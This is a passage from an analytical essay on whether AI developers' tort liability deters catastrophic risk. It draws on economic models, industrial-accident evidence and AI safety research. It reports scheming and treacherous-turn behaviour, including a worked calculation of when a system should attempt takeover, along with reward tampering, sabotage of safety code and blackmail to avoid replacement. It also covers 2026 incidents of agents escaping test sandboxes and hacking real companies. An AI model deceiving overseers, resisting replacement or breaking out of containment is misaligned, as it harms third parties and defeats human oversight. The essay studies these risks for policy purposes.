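The example may well put the danger too low. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones takes a 1 per cent chance of extinction over roughly the next decade as a fairly conservative starting point. Spread evenly over a thousand releases, that is a 1 in 100,000 chance for each one, or $800 billion of expected harm. Jones also considers values of life from $5 million to $15 million, but this range matters much less. In the original example, it gives an expected harm from extinction of between $40 billion and $120 billion.

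More frequent small accidents wouldn't close the gap between expected liability and expected harm either. If the $10 billion accident were certain, the company would expect to pay about $10 billion, but expected harm would rise to about $90 billion.

The last row of the table shows that it would help little if defendants could pay more. Weil told Daniel Filan in a 2024 interview that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, although Weil's own article assumed that insurers might cover as much as $1 trillion. Filan calculated that $10 billion would pay for about 1,000 deaths at the value regulators put on a life. Weil added that courts tend to award somewhat less per death.

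Claimants can sometimes collect from several companies, such as the one that built a model and another that adapted it. In a comment under his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil estimated that this would raise the largest harm anyone could pay for by less than a factor of ten. In the example, ten times the company's assets would close the $90 million gap but would not reduce the $80 billion.

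Courts can't fix this by multiplying the award for the catastrophe itself. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest consider defendants whom victims sue only some of the time. If victims sue half the time, courts can double the damages so that the defendant expects to pay the right amount. After extinction the chance of a lawsuit is zero, so the defendant expects to pay nothing however large the multiplier.

### When fewer accidents mean more danger

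So far the gap has only made the company indifferent to extinction. In some cases it could profit from making extinction more likely.

Suppose a developer finds a new training method that costs no more and halves the chance of the $10 billion accident, but raises the chance of extinction from 1 in a million to 2 in a million. This could happen if the method removes small, visible kinds of misbehaviour but makes a rare, hidden failure harder to detect. The company's expected liability would fall from $110 million to $60 million, even though expected harm would rise by almost $80 billion.

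If everyone died, the company would lose its own $100 billion even without a court order. An extra one-in-a-million chance of that costs it $100,000, so it still comes out $49.9 million ahead. On money alone, it would break even only if the new method added a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction, which would cost everyone else about $40 trillion.

This loss of its own assets also makes the last drop in the payment curve a little misleading. A company has no financial preference between a disaster that bankrupts it and one that ends the world, since it loses everything either way. It profits from reducing the risk of harms it would survive and pay for, while accepting more risk of either disaster.

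Weil conceded a weaker version of the problem in another comment under the same post, writing that liability could give companies strong reasons to eliminate warning shots "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk". He called this a potential Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people target it. He was discussing his own plan to award larger damages for near misses, which would also give companies more reason to eliminate them.

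The risk of catastrophe stays roughly the same in Weil's version but rises in the trade described above. Even his version could do lasting damage. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he accepts that developers' incentives would remain inadequate for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. A company that removed the warnings but kept the danger would put itself in that situation.

Many precautions reduce both small and large risks, and a developer that takes one of them makes everyone safer, whatever its motives. But when two precautions cost the same, expected liability gives a developer reason to choose the one that does more to reduce the harms it will have to pay for.

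### The developer's own death

An executive's fear of dying along with everyone else could in principle replace the missing $80 billion.

Weil's answer is that destroying the world is orders of magnitude less bad for a company than for the world. He imagines a system with a one-in-a-million chance of ending the world and a 50 per cent chance of making its developer $100 billion. The developer gains $50 billion in expectation, while the risk costs the world $80 billion at $10 million a life. (His comparison leaves out the customers. If they and other people stood to gain another $30 billion or more, the release would be worthwhile on these figures.)

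At the same value of life, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth about $10 to an executive. If she cares as much about ten relatives and 5,000 colleagues as about herself, avoiding that risk for all of them is worth about $50,000 to her. It would be worth $80 billion only if she cared that much about everybody alive.

Executives of AI companies tend to be rich, though, and may value their own lives far above the average. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), which studies how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth, offers a way to estimate that value. In its simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone.

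He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption of around $40,000. At that value, the gamble is worth taking, because a 1 per cent chance of losing six years' worth of consumption is an expected loss of about 6 per cent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. The gamble stops being worthwhile once people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

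When that happens depends on how quickly people come to value extra consumption less as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, which economists call log utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold first. That takes 40 years, over which people accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. Log utility corresponds to a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, and higher coefficients mean more aversion to risk. With a coefficient of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. With a coefficient of 3, the total risk is about 2 per cent.

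Other assumptions matter as much. If each year of using AI carries a 2 per cent risk, people should stop at once, even with log utility. But if AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, even more risk-averse people would accept a one-off risk of more than 25 per cent, because they would be trading one risk of death for another.

Jones notes that rich people should be less willing to take these gambles than poor ones. By his formula, an executive with 40 years to live, a coefficient of 2 and a hundred times the average consumption would value her life at roughly $110 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of losing it would therefore come to only $110,000, but a 1 per cent chance would come to $1.1 billion, enough to make her forgo a great deal of profit.

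Fear of death can therefore restrain a developer this risk-averse if she believes the risk is a few per cent, but it does very little about a one-in-a-million risk.

The developer may also be less risk averse than that. In slides from August 2025, beside the result for log utility, Jones wrote, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" If they aren't, a developer could willingly run a 30 per cent risk when most of the other people exposed to it would refuse even a 3 per cent risk. She would still be harming them by exposing them to it, even though she faces the same chance of dying.

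Jones's calculations don't include this conflict, because everyone in his model shares the growth and the danger equally. A selfish person then wants what a benevolent planner would want, and the size of the population cancels out. But a developer gets an unusually large share of the growth. Jones also points out that his method treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than he calculates.

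Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much a population should spend, out of self-interest, to reduce the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. To allow for uncertainty about how well the spending would work, Jones ran 10 million simulations in which people cared nothing for future generations. In about 65 per cent of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk, and in about a third it was to spend nothing. The citizens in these simulations decide together, whereas a developer bears the full cost of a precaution and gets one eight-billionth of the protection.

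### When the developer doesn't believe in the risk

Filan doubted that external costs were the problem. Many people put the chance of doom from AI above 10 per cent, he said, and a risk that high is already terrible for the people running the companies. If they carry on anyway, they may be underestimating the danger, and making them liable for harm to others won't help much if they don't expect the harm to happen. In the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

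Weil asked whether Filan meant a 10 per cent risk from a specific system. Filan said perhaps not, and that he was thinking of AI development in general. The difference matters because a total risk of about 10 per cent could come from a thousand releases that each carry a 1 in 10,000 risk. An executive who values her life at $10 million would put the personal cost of each release at $1,000, and might approve it even with an accurate view of the danger. The cost to everyone would be $8 trillion per release. The external cost would then be the main problem, even though the overall risk is high.

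Mistaken belief and external cost can also occur together. A developer takes into account roughly the probability she believes in multiplied by the loss she would bear. Suppose the true risk from a release is 1 per cent but she thinks it is 1 in a million. If her own life is valued at $10 million, she counts the danger as a $10 cost. Correcting her belief would raise that to $100,000. Making her bear the loss of all 8 billion lives, without correcting her belief, would raise it to $80 billion, which is still far below the true expected cost of $800 trillion but enough to stop most projects.

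So liability could greatly change the behavior of a developer who was wrong about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of 10,000, if anyone could collect the damages, but not that of a developer who was sure the probability was zero. Weil accepted that liability alone would have less effect on companies whose leaders dismiss extinction, and mentioned Yann LeCun, then at Meta, as someone who didn't really believe in the risk.

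Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds two reasons to expect such mistakes from frontier AI developers: overconfidence and the winner's curse (the tendency for the highest bidder in an auction to be the one who overestimated the prize). He describes both as typical of a young industry with many venture-backed startups. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for an insurance mandate, so he has a stake in this conclusion, but it is plausible. If ten companies can build a dangerous system and each makes its own guess about the risk, the most optimistic will probably build it first.

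Weil's remedy for mistaken belief is also insurance. He would require developers to buy liability cover before they train or release advanced systems, so a company whose leaders dismissed the danger would have to persuade an insurer, which loses money if it underestimates claims.

This should work for harms that an insurer might have to pay for. But an insurer sets its premium by the claims it expects, and it expects none after extinction. An underwriter who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent would charge nothing extra for it. Her estimate could raise the premium only if courts added the risk of catastrophe to the damages for near misses, since the insurer would have to pay those.

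## Deterring the smaller harms that lead to a catastrophe

Someone can accept all five premises and still deny that the conclusion follows. On this view, nobody will pay for extinction, but companies will pay when their AI systems steal, defraud, break into computers or injure people, and some of the precautions they take to avoid paying also make extinction less likely. Similarly, a landlord who replaces old wiring to avoid the cost of small fires also makes it less likely that the whole block burns down, even if he could never pay for that damage.

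An example from Weil shows how this might work, although he uses it to argue for larger penalties. A company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system trusted to monitor it. The drug makes the participants very ill, and they sue. If 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages come to $10 million.

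A company that expected to pay this bill might test its systems for deception before release, or build a monitor that is harder to fool. Either measure could also stop a more ambitious system from deceiving its overseers about something far more dangerous than one trial.

### What the reply needs

Liability for smaller harms can help prevent a catastrophe only if three things are true. The smaller harm and the catastrophe must share a cause. The company must choose a precaution that acts on that cause. And the smaller harm must be likely enough that the company expects to pay for it before any catastrophe.

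There is some reason to expect the smaller harms and the catastrophe to have common causes. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists ways an AI system could gain power against its designers' wishes, including stealing money, hacking into other computers, using the extra computing power to run more copies of itself, and blackmailing people into working for it. Most of these would wrong somebody who could sue. But Carlsmith adds that such a system could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services, and its customers would then have nothing to sue over.

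Even when the small harm and the catastrophe share a cause, the company may choose a precaution that deals only with the small harm. Suppose an AI agent that keeps a firm's accounts steals from clients because it has learned to pursue money by any available means. The developer could find out how the agent learned this and train it differently, or it could cap each transfer at $1,000 and refund anyone who complains. The cap might be the cheaper way to reduce damages, but the agent would be just as inclined to steal and could still do harm in other ways.

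People already sue over the smaller harms. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy, and a Minnesota solar company that sued Google over false claims in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. It also reports a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits. Cases like these give developers a reason to make their systems more reliable. But a developer could stop a chatbot from inventing refund policies without learning whether a more capable system would try to seize power. Whether these lawsuits also help prevent catastrophes therefore depends largely on what the accidents and the catastrophes have in common.

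### What the company would pay for

In the running example, a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages for a compensable accident, $10 million for a bankrupting one and nothing for extinction. A precaution that halves the probability of all three would save the developer $55 million in expected damages. The developer would therefore pay $50 million for it but not $60 million, although society would gain about $40 billion at either price.

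| What the precaution halves | Most the company would pay | Worth to society |
|---|---|---|
| All three risks | $55 million | $40.1 billion |
| Only the compensable accident | $50 million | $50 million |
| Only the bankrupting accident | $5 million | $50 million |
| Only extinction | Nothing | $40 billion |

If the precaution costs $50 million, ordinary liability leads the company to take it, which also halves the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks effective precautions are cheap could reasonably be satisfied with that. But the company will wrongly refuse the same precaution at any price between $55 million and $40.1 billion, and some precautions are expensive. Weil told Filan that if a company thinks releasing a system creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, he wants it to wait, perhaps six months, for better tools to understand how the system works. If the system would earn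 $1 billion a year, the delay would cost about $500 million, roughly nine times what the company would save in damages even if waiting halved all three risks.

The company's budget also depends on how likely the compensable accident is, even if the risk of extinction stays the same. If the chance of that accident were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the company would pay up to $505 million for the precaution that halves both risks. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would pay no more than $5.5 million.

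Customers may add to this budget. In his article on regulation by insurance, Trout finds that liability matters less for accidents that hurt a company's own customers than for those that hurt third parties, because customers will pay more for a safer product. A developer might therefore buy the $60 million precaution if it also attracted customers. But customers can reward only the safety they can see, and few could tell whether a chatbot's developer had halved the risk of extinction. Trout reports that companies tend to take less care when customers find safety harder to judge.

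A company can reduce the damages it pays by spending on lawyers instead of precautions. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, warned that companies facing Weil's larger penalties might find a powerful legal team a safer investment than safety. Ordinary damages create the same incentive. Lawyers who won half of the company's cases would save it $55 million, as much as the precaution that halves all three risks, without reducing the danger to anyone else.

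### Systems that behave well until they can succeed

The example so far assumes that smaller accidents will give the developer a reason to deal with the most dangerous systems. In 2014, Bostrom described one way this could fail, which he called the treacherous turn. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) quotes his definition, in which a system behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to remake the world according to its own goals.

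*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that a system with bad goals would defeat its own purposes if it revealed those goals while people could still modify it or shut it down. The review compares such a system to the two older daughters in *King Lear*, who professed boundless love for their father only while it served their goals.

Such a system would avoid the thefts and frauds that might expose it, so nobody would have a reason to sue. Its good record would even lower the damages its developer expected to pay. The developer would then have less reason to take precautions just as the system was becoming more dangerous.

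*Scheming AIs* points out that Bostrom's definition also covers systems that cooperate at first without any explicit plan to take power later. A developer could search such a system for hidden plans, correctly find none, and still be in danger. Carlsmith adds that a system might keep behaving well long after its release, until something changes its incentives, such as disruption caused by other AI systems.

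In his interview with Filan, Weil gave several reasons to expect smaller accidents anyway. Some systems will be too weak to get away with what they try. Others will have narrow or short-term goals, like the system in the drug trial, which might not care if people discovered the fraud after it had its results. Even an ambitious system might act early, because its developers could retrain it and change its goals while it waited.

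The risk of retraining affects whether a system does better to attempt a takeover now or wait. For illustration, suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 90 per cent chance in six months. If there is a 2 per cent chance each month that its developers will retrain it, waiting gives it about an 80 per cent chance overall, which is better than acting now. If the monthly chance is 10 per cent, waiting gives it only about a 48 per cent chance, so it does slightly better to act now.

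This helps liability less than it might seem to. If an attempt has an even chance of success, Weil said, the risk is already so large that no company could pay the award. Only attempts that nearly always fail and do limited damage would keep a developer careful. But Carlsmith observes that strategically sophisticated systems are less likely to make such attempts unless they expect their developers to retrain them very soon.

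Weil had another reply, which seems better. Developers can vary a system in many ways, and even if one version would never cause a smaller accident, a very similar one might. A developer that can't be sure which version it will get has to plan for both. If it thinks a clumsy deceiver is nine times as likely as a patient one, it has good reason to pay for precautions against deception, and these may restrain the patient system too. But they may not, because a test that catches only clumsy deceivers would miss the skilful ones and could make the developer wrongly confident that its system is safe.

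There is little direct evidence about how common treacherous turns would be. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce one by deep reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The researchers used simple environments and set up the rewards so that an agent would earn more reward by making a treacherous turn. None arose naturally, though the researchers could easily instil similar behaviour by tampering with the training data or having the agents imitate examples. The agents were too simple for us to learn much about systems able to plan against their developers, but the result does suggest that a treacherous turn won't always appear just because it would be rewarded.

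The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raised a more general objection in *Superintelligence* (2015), an essay that shares its main title with Bostrom's book. He objected that Bostrom's arguments show terrible outcomes to be possible, while people discuss those outcomes as if they were likely. This is a fair warning, but a treacherous turn doesn't have to be likely to be a problem here. If patient systems accounted for just a tenth of the extinction risk in the running example, their expected harm would be $8 billion, more than 70 times the company's entire expected liability.

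### Removing the accidents and keeping the danger

A company can also get rid of the smaller accidents itself without making its systems much safer. This is tempting because, in the table, halving the risk of the compensable accident alone is worth $50 million to the company, only $5 million less than halving all three risks.

Suppose a thorough fix that halves all three costs $40 million. If it were the only option, the company would buy it and come out $15 million ahead. But suppose an engineer finds a filter that costs $30 million and halves only the compensable accident. The filter would leave the company $20 million ahead, so it buys that instead. The thorough fix would then save the company only another $30 million, less than the fix costs, so the company never buys it. As a result, society loses a reduction in extinction risk worth $40 billion.

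Weil admits that this could happen but sees no strong reason to think the cheapest ways of reducing small harms would fail to reduce the large ones in proportion. He gives no reason to expect a proportional reduction, though, and a developer choosing the cheaper of two measures has little financial reason to find out whether it achieves one.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a trend that might fit this worry. AI incidents seem to be getting rarer per use, while the largest losses from a single incident are growing. Companies would produce this pattern if they fixed the common failures but not the worst ones. They would also produce it if they started using AI for more important work, which is how the paper explains the larger losses.

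Smaller accidents can also do some good. Carlsmith expects serious but contained failures to lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and changes in safety standards. His example is nuclear power, where a few high-profile accidents contributed to large reductions in its use in countries such as the United States (reductions that he thinks plausibly did more harm than good). If a company removes the visible failures but not the danger, regulators and competitors lose evidence that might have made them act.

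A commenter on Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* wanted a policy that discouraged all bad outcomes without discouraging small, early warnings of disaster. Ordinary damages can't do this, because they make companies pay for those warnings.

Liability also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. A developer that catches its system trying to escape from a test, before anyone is hurt, owes no damages, but publishing the incident may help a later claimant prove that the developer knew about the danger. Insurers won't necessarily insist on openness. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found cases of insurers encouraging policyholders to avoid liability by hiding information.

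### Too little time for a lawsuit

The same commenter argued that courts might be too slow. After a large incident, they would have to resolve an extremely complex case while the damage was still affecting the economy and the political system. By then, whoever was responsible might already control the future.

Weil's answer is again that companies only need to expect liability. In his interview with Filan, he said that companies would ideally try so hard to avoid judgments that there would never be any. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, since some victims might not sue and juries vary. Weil agreed that more would be better, but said that in principle none are needed. He accepted in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts couldn't create this expectation by themselves in a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump in AI capabilities, because early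 cases would not finish in time. A legislature would have to set the rules beforehand.

The running example supports Weil. Suppose a compensable accident always precedes extinction, but by too little time for anyone to sue. The company then escapes a $10 billion bill in one case in a million, which lowers its expected liability by only $10,000. Of every 10,000 compensable accidents, 9,999 lead to no catastrophe, and the courts have time to deal with them.

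Speed weakens deterrence more if the company expects AI to transform the world before any court can make it pay. If a developer thinks there is an even chance that in three years it will be too powerful to sue or money will no longer matter to it, its expected liability falls by half, and it would pay at most $27.5 million for the precaution that halves all three risks.

Rapid progress could also make the smaller accidents less likely. If systems go from harmless to overwhelmingly capable in a few weeks, they spend very little time at the stage where they can do real damage but would fail at anything larger. Carlsmith adds that faster progress leaves people less time to gain experience with failures and correct them. The prospect of paying damages can give a developer a reason to look for a solution before an accident, but the developer would still lack what it would have learned from one.

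### When smaller accidents are unlikely

Weil's answer about expectations works only if companies do expect some accidents. He told the commenter that his framework wouldn't work very well if the key decision-makers expected warning shots to be rare, because the threat of damages deters a large disaster only if that kind of disaster is linked to smaller, more probable accidents. When Filan pressed him on the same point, he acknowledged that some classes of catastrophe might have no near misses.

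He was defending a scheme in which companies would pay extra for near misses. His concession weakens the case for ordinary liability alone even more, because a company then pays only for the harm that actually happened. Even for a fairly likely accident, it would pay very little compared with the danger.

Because deterrence depends on what the decision-makers expect, a confident developer may ignore accidents that outsiders think are quite likely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil hoped that his insurance requirement would also deal with companies that don't expect many warning shots. The requirement should help when the insurer expects more accidents than the developer does, but sometimes neither will expect any. Weil later conceded that if both are confident that the cases he has in mind are very unlikely, a developer may rationally take more risk than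 society should accept.

Nobody knows how much of the danger is like this. Weil said he didn't know how probable harms of different sizes are, or whether some kinds of failure have little connection with near misses, though he suspected that most have some connection. He would want other policy tools for any that don't, but in his reply to the commenter he wrote that it wasn't clear to him that any politically viable policy would do much to reduce those risks.

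## Evidence on whether small accidents and catastrophes share causes

The common cause hypothesis holds that minor accidents and disasters result from the same failures. Safety engineers have long argued about whether it is true. If it is true of AI, a developer that works to prevent ordinary accidents to avoid paying for them will often make a catastrophe less likely too.

How much less likely a catastrophe becomes depends on the elasticity, meaning the percentage fall in the risk of catastrophe for each 1 per cent fall in compensable harm when the developer takes a precaution. At an elasticity of 1, a precaution that cuts compensable harm by 20 per cent also cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, while at zero it leaves that risk unchanged. Nobody seems to have measured this elasticity for AI, so the best place to start is older industries.

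### Heinrich's triangle

The hypothesis goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published a study of industrial accidents in 1931. According to The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, he looked at around 1,500 organisations and concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety trainers usually draw this as a triangle. Heinrich thought accidents at every level generally had the same causes, so a firm could prevent the rare serious injuries by addressing the frequent minor ones.

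Heinrich's figures are hard to trust. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* cites Fred Manuele, who pointed out in a 2002 book that Heinrich had changed the ratio in later editions without explaining why. Nobody can check the figures because the original data are no longer available. Heinrich also blamed 88 per cent of accidents on unsafe acts and only 10 per cent on unsafe machines, which gave later managers a reason to concentrate on how their staff behaved.

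The pyramid shape has held up better than the numbers. *Serious work accidents and their causes*, a 2015 article on European data, notes that accident statistics in most countries form some kind of pyramid. But a pyramid shows only that small accidents are more common than large ones, which would be true even if the two shared no causes.

Suppose a chemical plant has 300 falls and 30 small leaks a year, all equally costly, and that only a leak can lead to an explosion. Non-slip floors that prevent half the falls would cut the plant's accident costs by 45 per cent but not change the chance of an explosion. Better valves that prevent half the leaks would cut those costs by less than 5 per cent but halve the chance of an explosion. The elasticity is zero for the floors and 11 for the valves.

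### Near misses on the railways

A proper test has to compare the causes of accidents with those of near misses. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005) made this comparison using incidents from one British railway company in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*. In a 2004 journal article on the same question, they sorted causes into 21 types and compared incidents that killed or injured someone, incidents that only damaged property, and near misses. Only three of the 21 types differed significantly in proportion between these groups, which they described as qualified support for the hypothesis that accidents and near misses share causes.

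Three differences in 21 comparisons is not many, since chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5 per cent threshold. But a test can miss real differences if there are too few incidents of each kind. *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007), a later Dutch study of trains that passed a red signal, fits with the result. It found the same patterns of causes in accidents and near misses.

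Trains passing red signals are about the most favourable case for the claim that small accidents and catastrophes share causes. The near miss and the collision both begin with a driver passing the signal, and whether the train hits anything depends largely on whether another train happens to be in the way.

*Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses* (Thoroman, Salmon and Goode, 2020) defines the hypothesis more broadly, as the claim that similar networks of influencing factors may contribute to both near misses and accidents. This version is easier to satisfy, since tired staff or a rushed schedule can contribute to almost any incident. It is also less useful to a company choosing a precaution, because fixing one factor in the network may prevent many small accidents but hardly any large ones.

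### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urgently recommended an independent panel, which BP set up and paid for. Former secretary of state James Baker led the panel, which examined all five of BP's American refineries.

The central distinction in the report by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is between personal safety, which concerns injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls, and process safety. The panel defined process safety as preventing leaks, equipment malfunctions, corrosion, metal fatigue and similar conditions, as quoted in EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007). The explosion was a process safety accident.

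BP's personal injury rates had improved significantly before the explosion. The panel, quoted by Izundu, concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates as an indication of acceptable process safety performance". The U.S. Department of Energy (2007) added in a safety advisory that relying on these rates created a false sense of confidence. The federal workplace safety regulator fined BP more than $21 million, but only after the explosion.

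The panel studied BP's management but not its legal bills, so its report doesn't show how much the cost of injury claims shaped the company's priorities. But BP's record shows that a company can work hard to reduce small accidents, succeed, and still have a disaster. If managers take the drop in small accidents as a reason to spend less on other dangers, the elasticity could even be negative.

This is compatible with the railway studies. A train that passes a red signal harmlessly is like a small leak at a refinery, because either could have become a disaster in slightly different circumstances, whereas a worker's fall could not have become an explosion. For AI, then, much depends on whether the failures that people sue over could also have become disasters.

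### Small and severe misbehaviour in language models

Several experiments have tested whether a language model that learns to misbehave in small ways goes on to misbehave in worse ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, from 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could cheat. Early tasks rewarded it for flattering a user's political opinions, and later ones for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not had in training. It rewrote the code to increase its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000.

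Training the model not to cheat on the early tasks made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. So the minor and severe misbehaviour had a common cause.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The trained model then gave malicious or anti-human answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code was the same.

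Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic got a similar result with tasks from the company's real training process. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, they describe a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then became more deceptive in general. When they asked it to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

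The researchers tried two remedies. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, which closely resembles BP's experience. The other remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating almost every time it could, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. A developer could therefore greatly reduce either the minor or the severe misbehaviour without doing much about the other, even though both had the same origin.

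Researchers deliberately created the conditions for misbehaviour in all these studies, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026. The experiments show that small and severe failures in language models can share a cause, but not how often they do.

A developer also has to find failures before it can fix them, and models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

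Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models control of a fictional company's email. One model, Claude Opus 4, discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 55 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Because the runs were grouped by what the model said, something other than awareness of the test could explain part of the gap. Bronson Schoen and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* by altering models' written reasoning, and found that awareness of a test makes covert misbehaviour rarer.

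Lawsuits mostly arise from real use, so they could in principle expose failures that tests miss. But a developer that wants to avoid lawsuits will normally test its precautions, and a model that detects the tests could make a weak precaution look effective.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents running on experimental models with reduced safeguards escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of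 them had joined the attack.

The known damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind. Its investigators believe that the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored. On either account, the agents seem to have attacked another company to do well in a test, so recognizing that it is in a test won't always restrain a system.

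The Anadolu Agency report *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It is less clear that the attack was a near miss, meaning one that could easily have bankrupted the company or ended the courts. The agents gave no sign of wanting power, and it would have taken a much more destructive attack to bankrupt a company of OpenAI's size. Some security researchers blamed human error in setting up the test, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

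But a badly isolated test environment is more like a leaking valve than a worker's fall. The defences that failed in July are ones a developer would also need against a more capable system with worse aims. The developer would have to contain the system, notice if it got out, and stop it.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, that OpenAI ignored or missed smaller warnings in the weeks before the attack, including signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also says that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

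Many small escapes and one serious break-in look rather like Heinrich's triangle, and here too the small events may not share causes with the serious one. IBTimes UK points out that the figure of 80 doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Outsiders would need details of each escape to know whether it had the same causes as the break-in, and OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 by the time California sued.

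### Who sued, and for what

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, decided not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers could build better defences. According to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview, his reasons for not suing were that he thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation and that his company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers.

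Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in a complaint dated 29 September. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The complaint also relies on a statute, in force since January 2026, that prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

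LASST may find it harder to show that it suffered a loss. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, the group says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack. It wants a court order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and change how the company develops AI. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

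Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, cited the escapes on 28 September when he asked a judge for emergency restrictions on ChatGPT (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). He also wanted OpenAI to stop building new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

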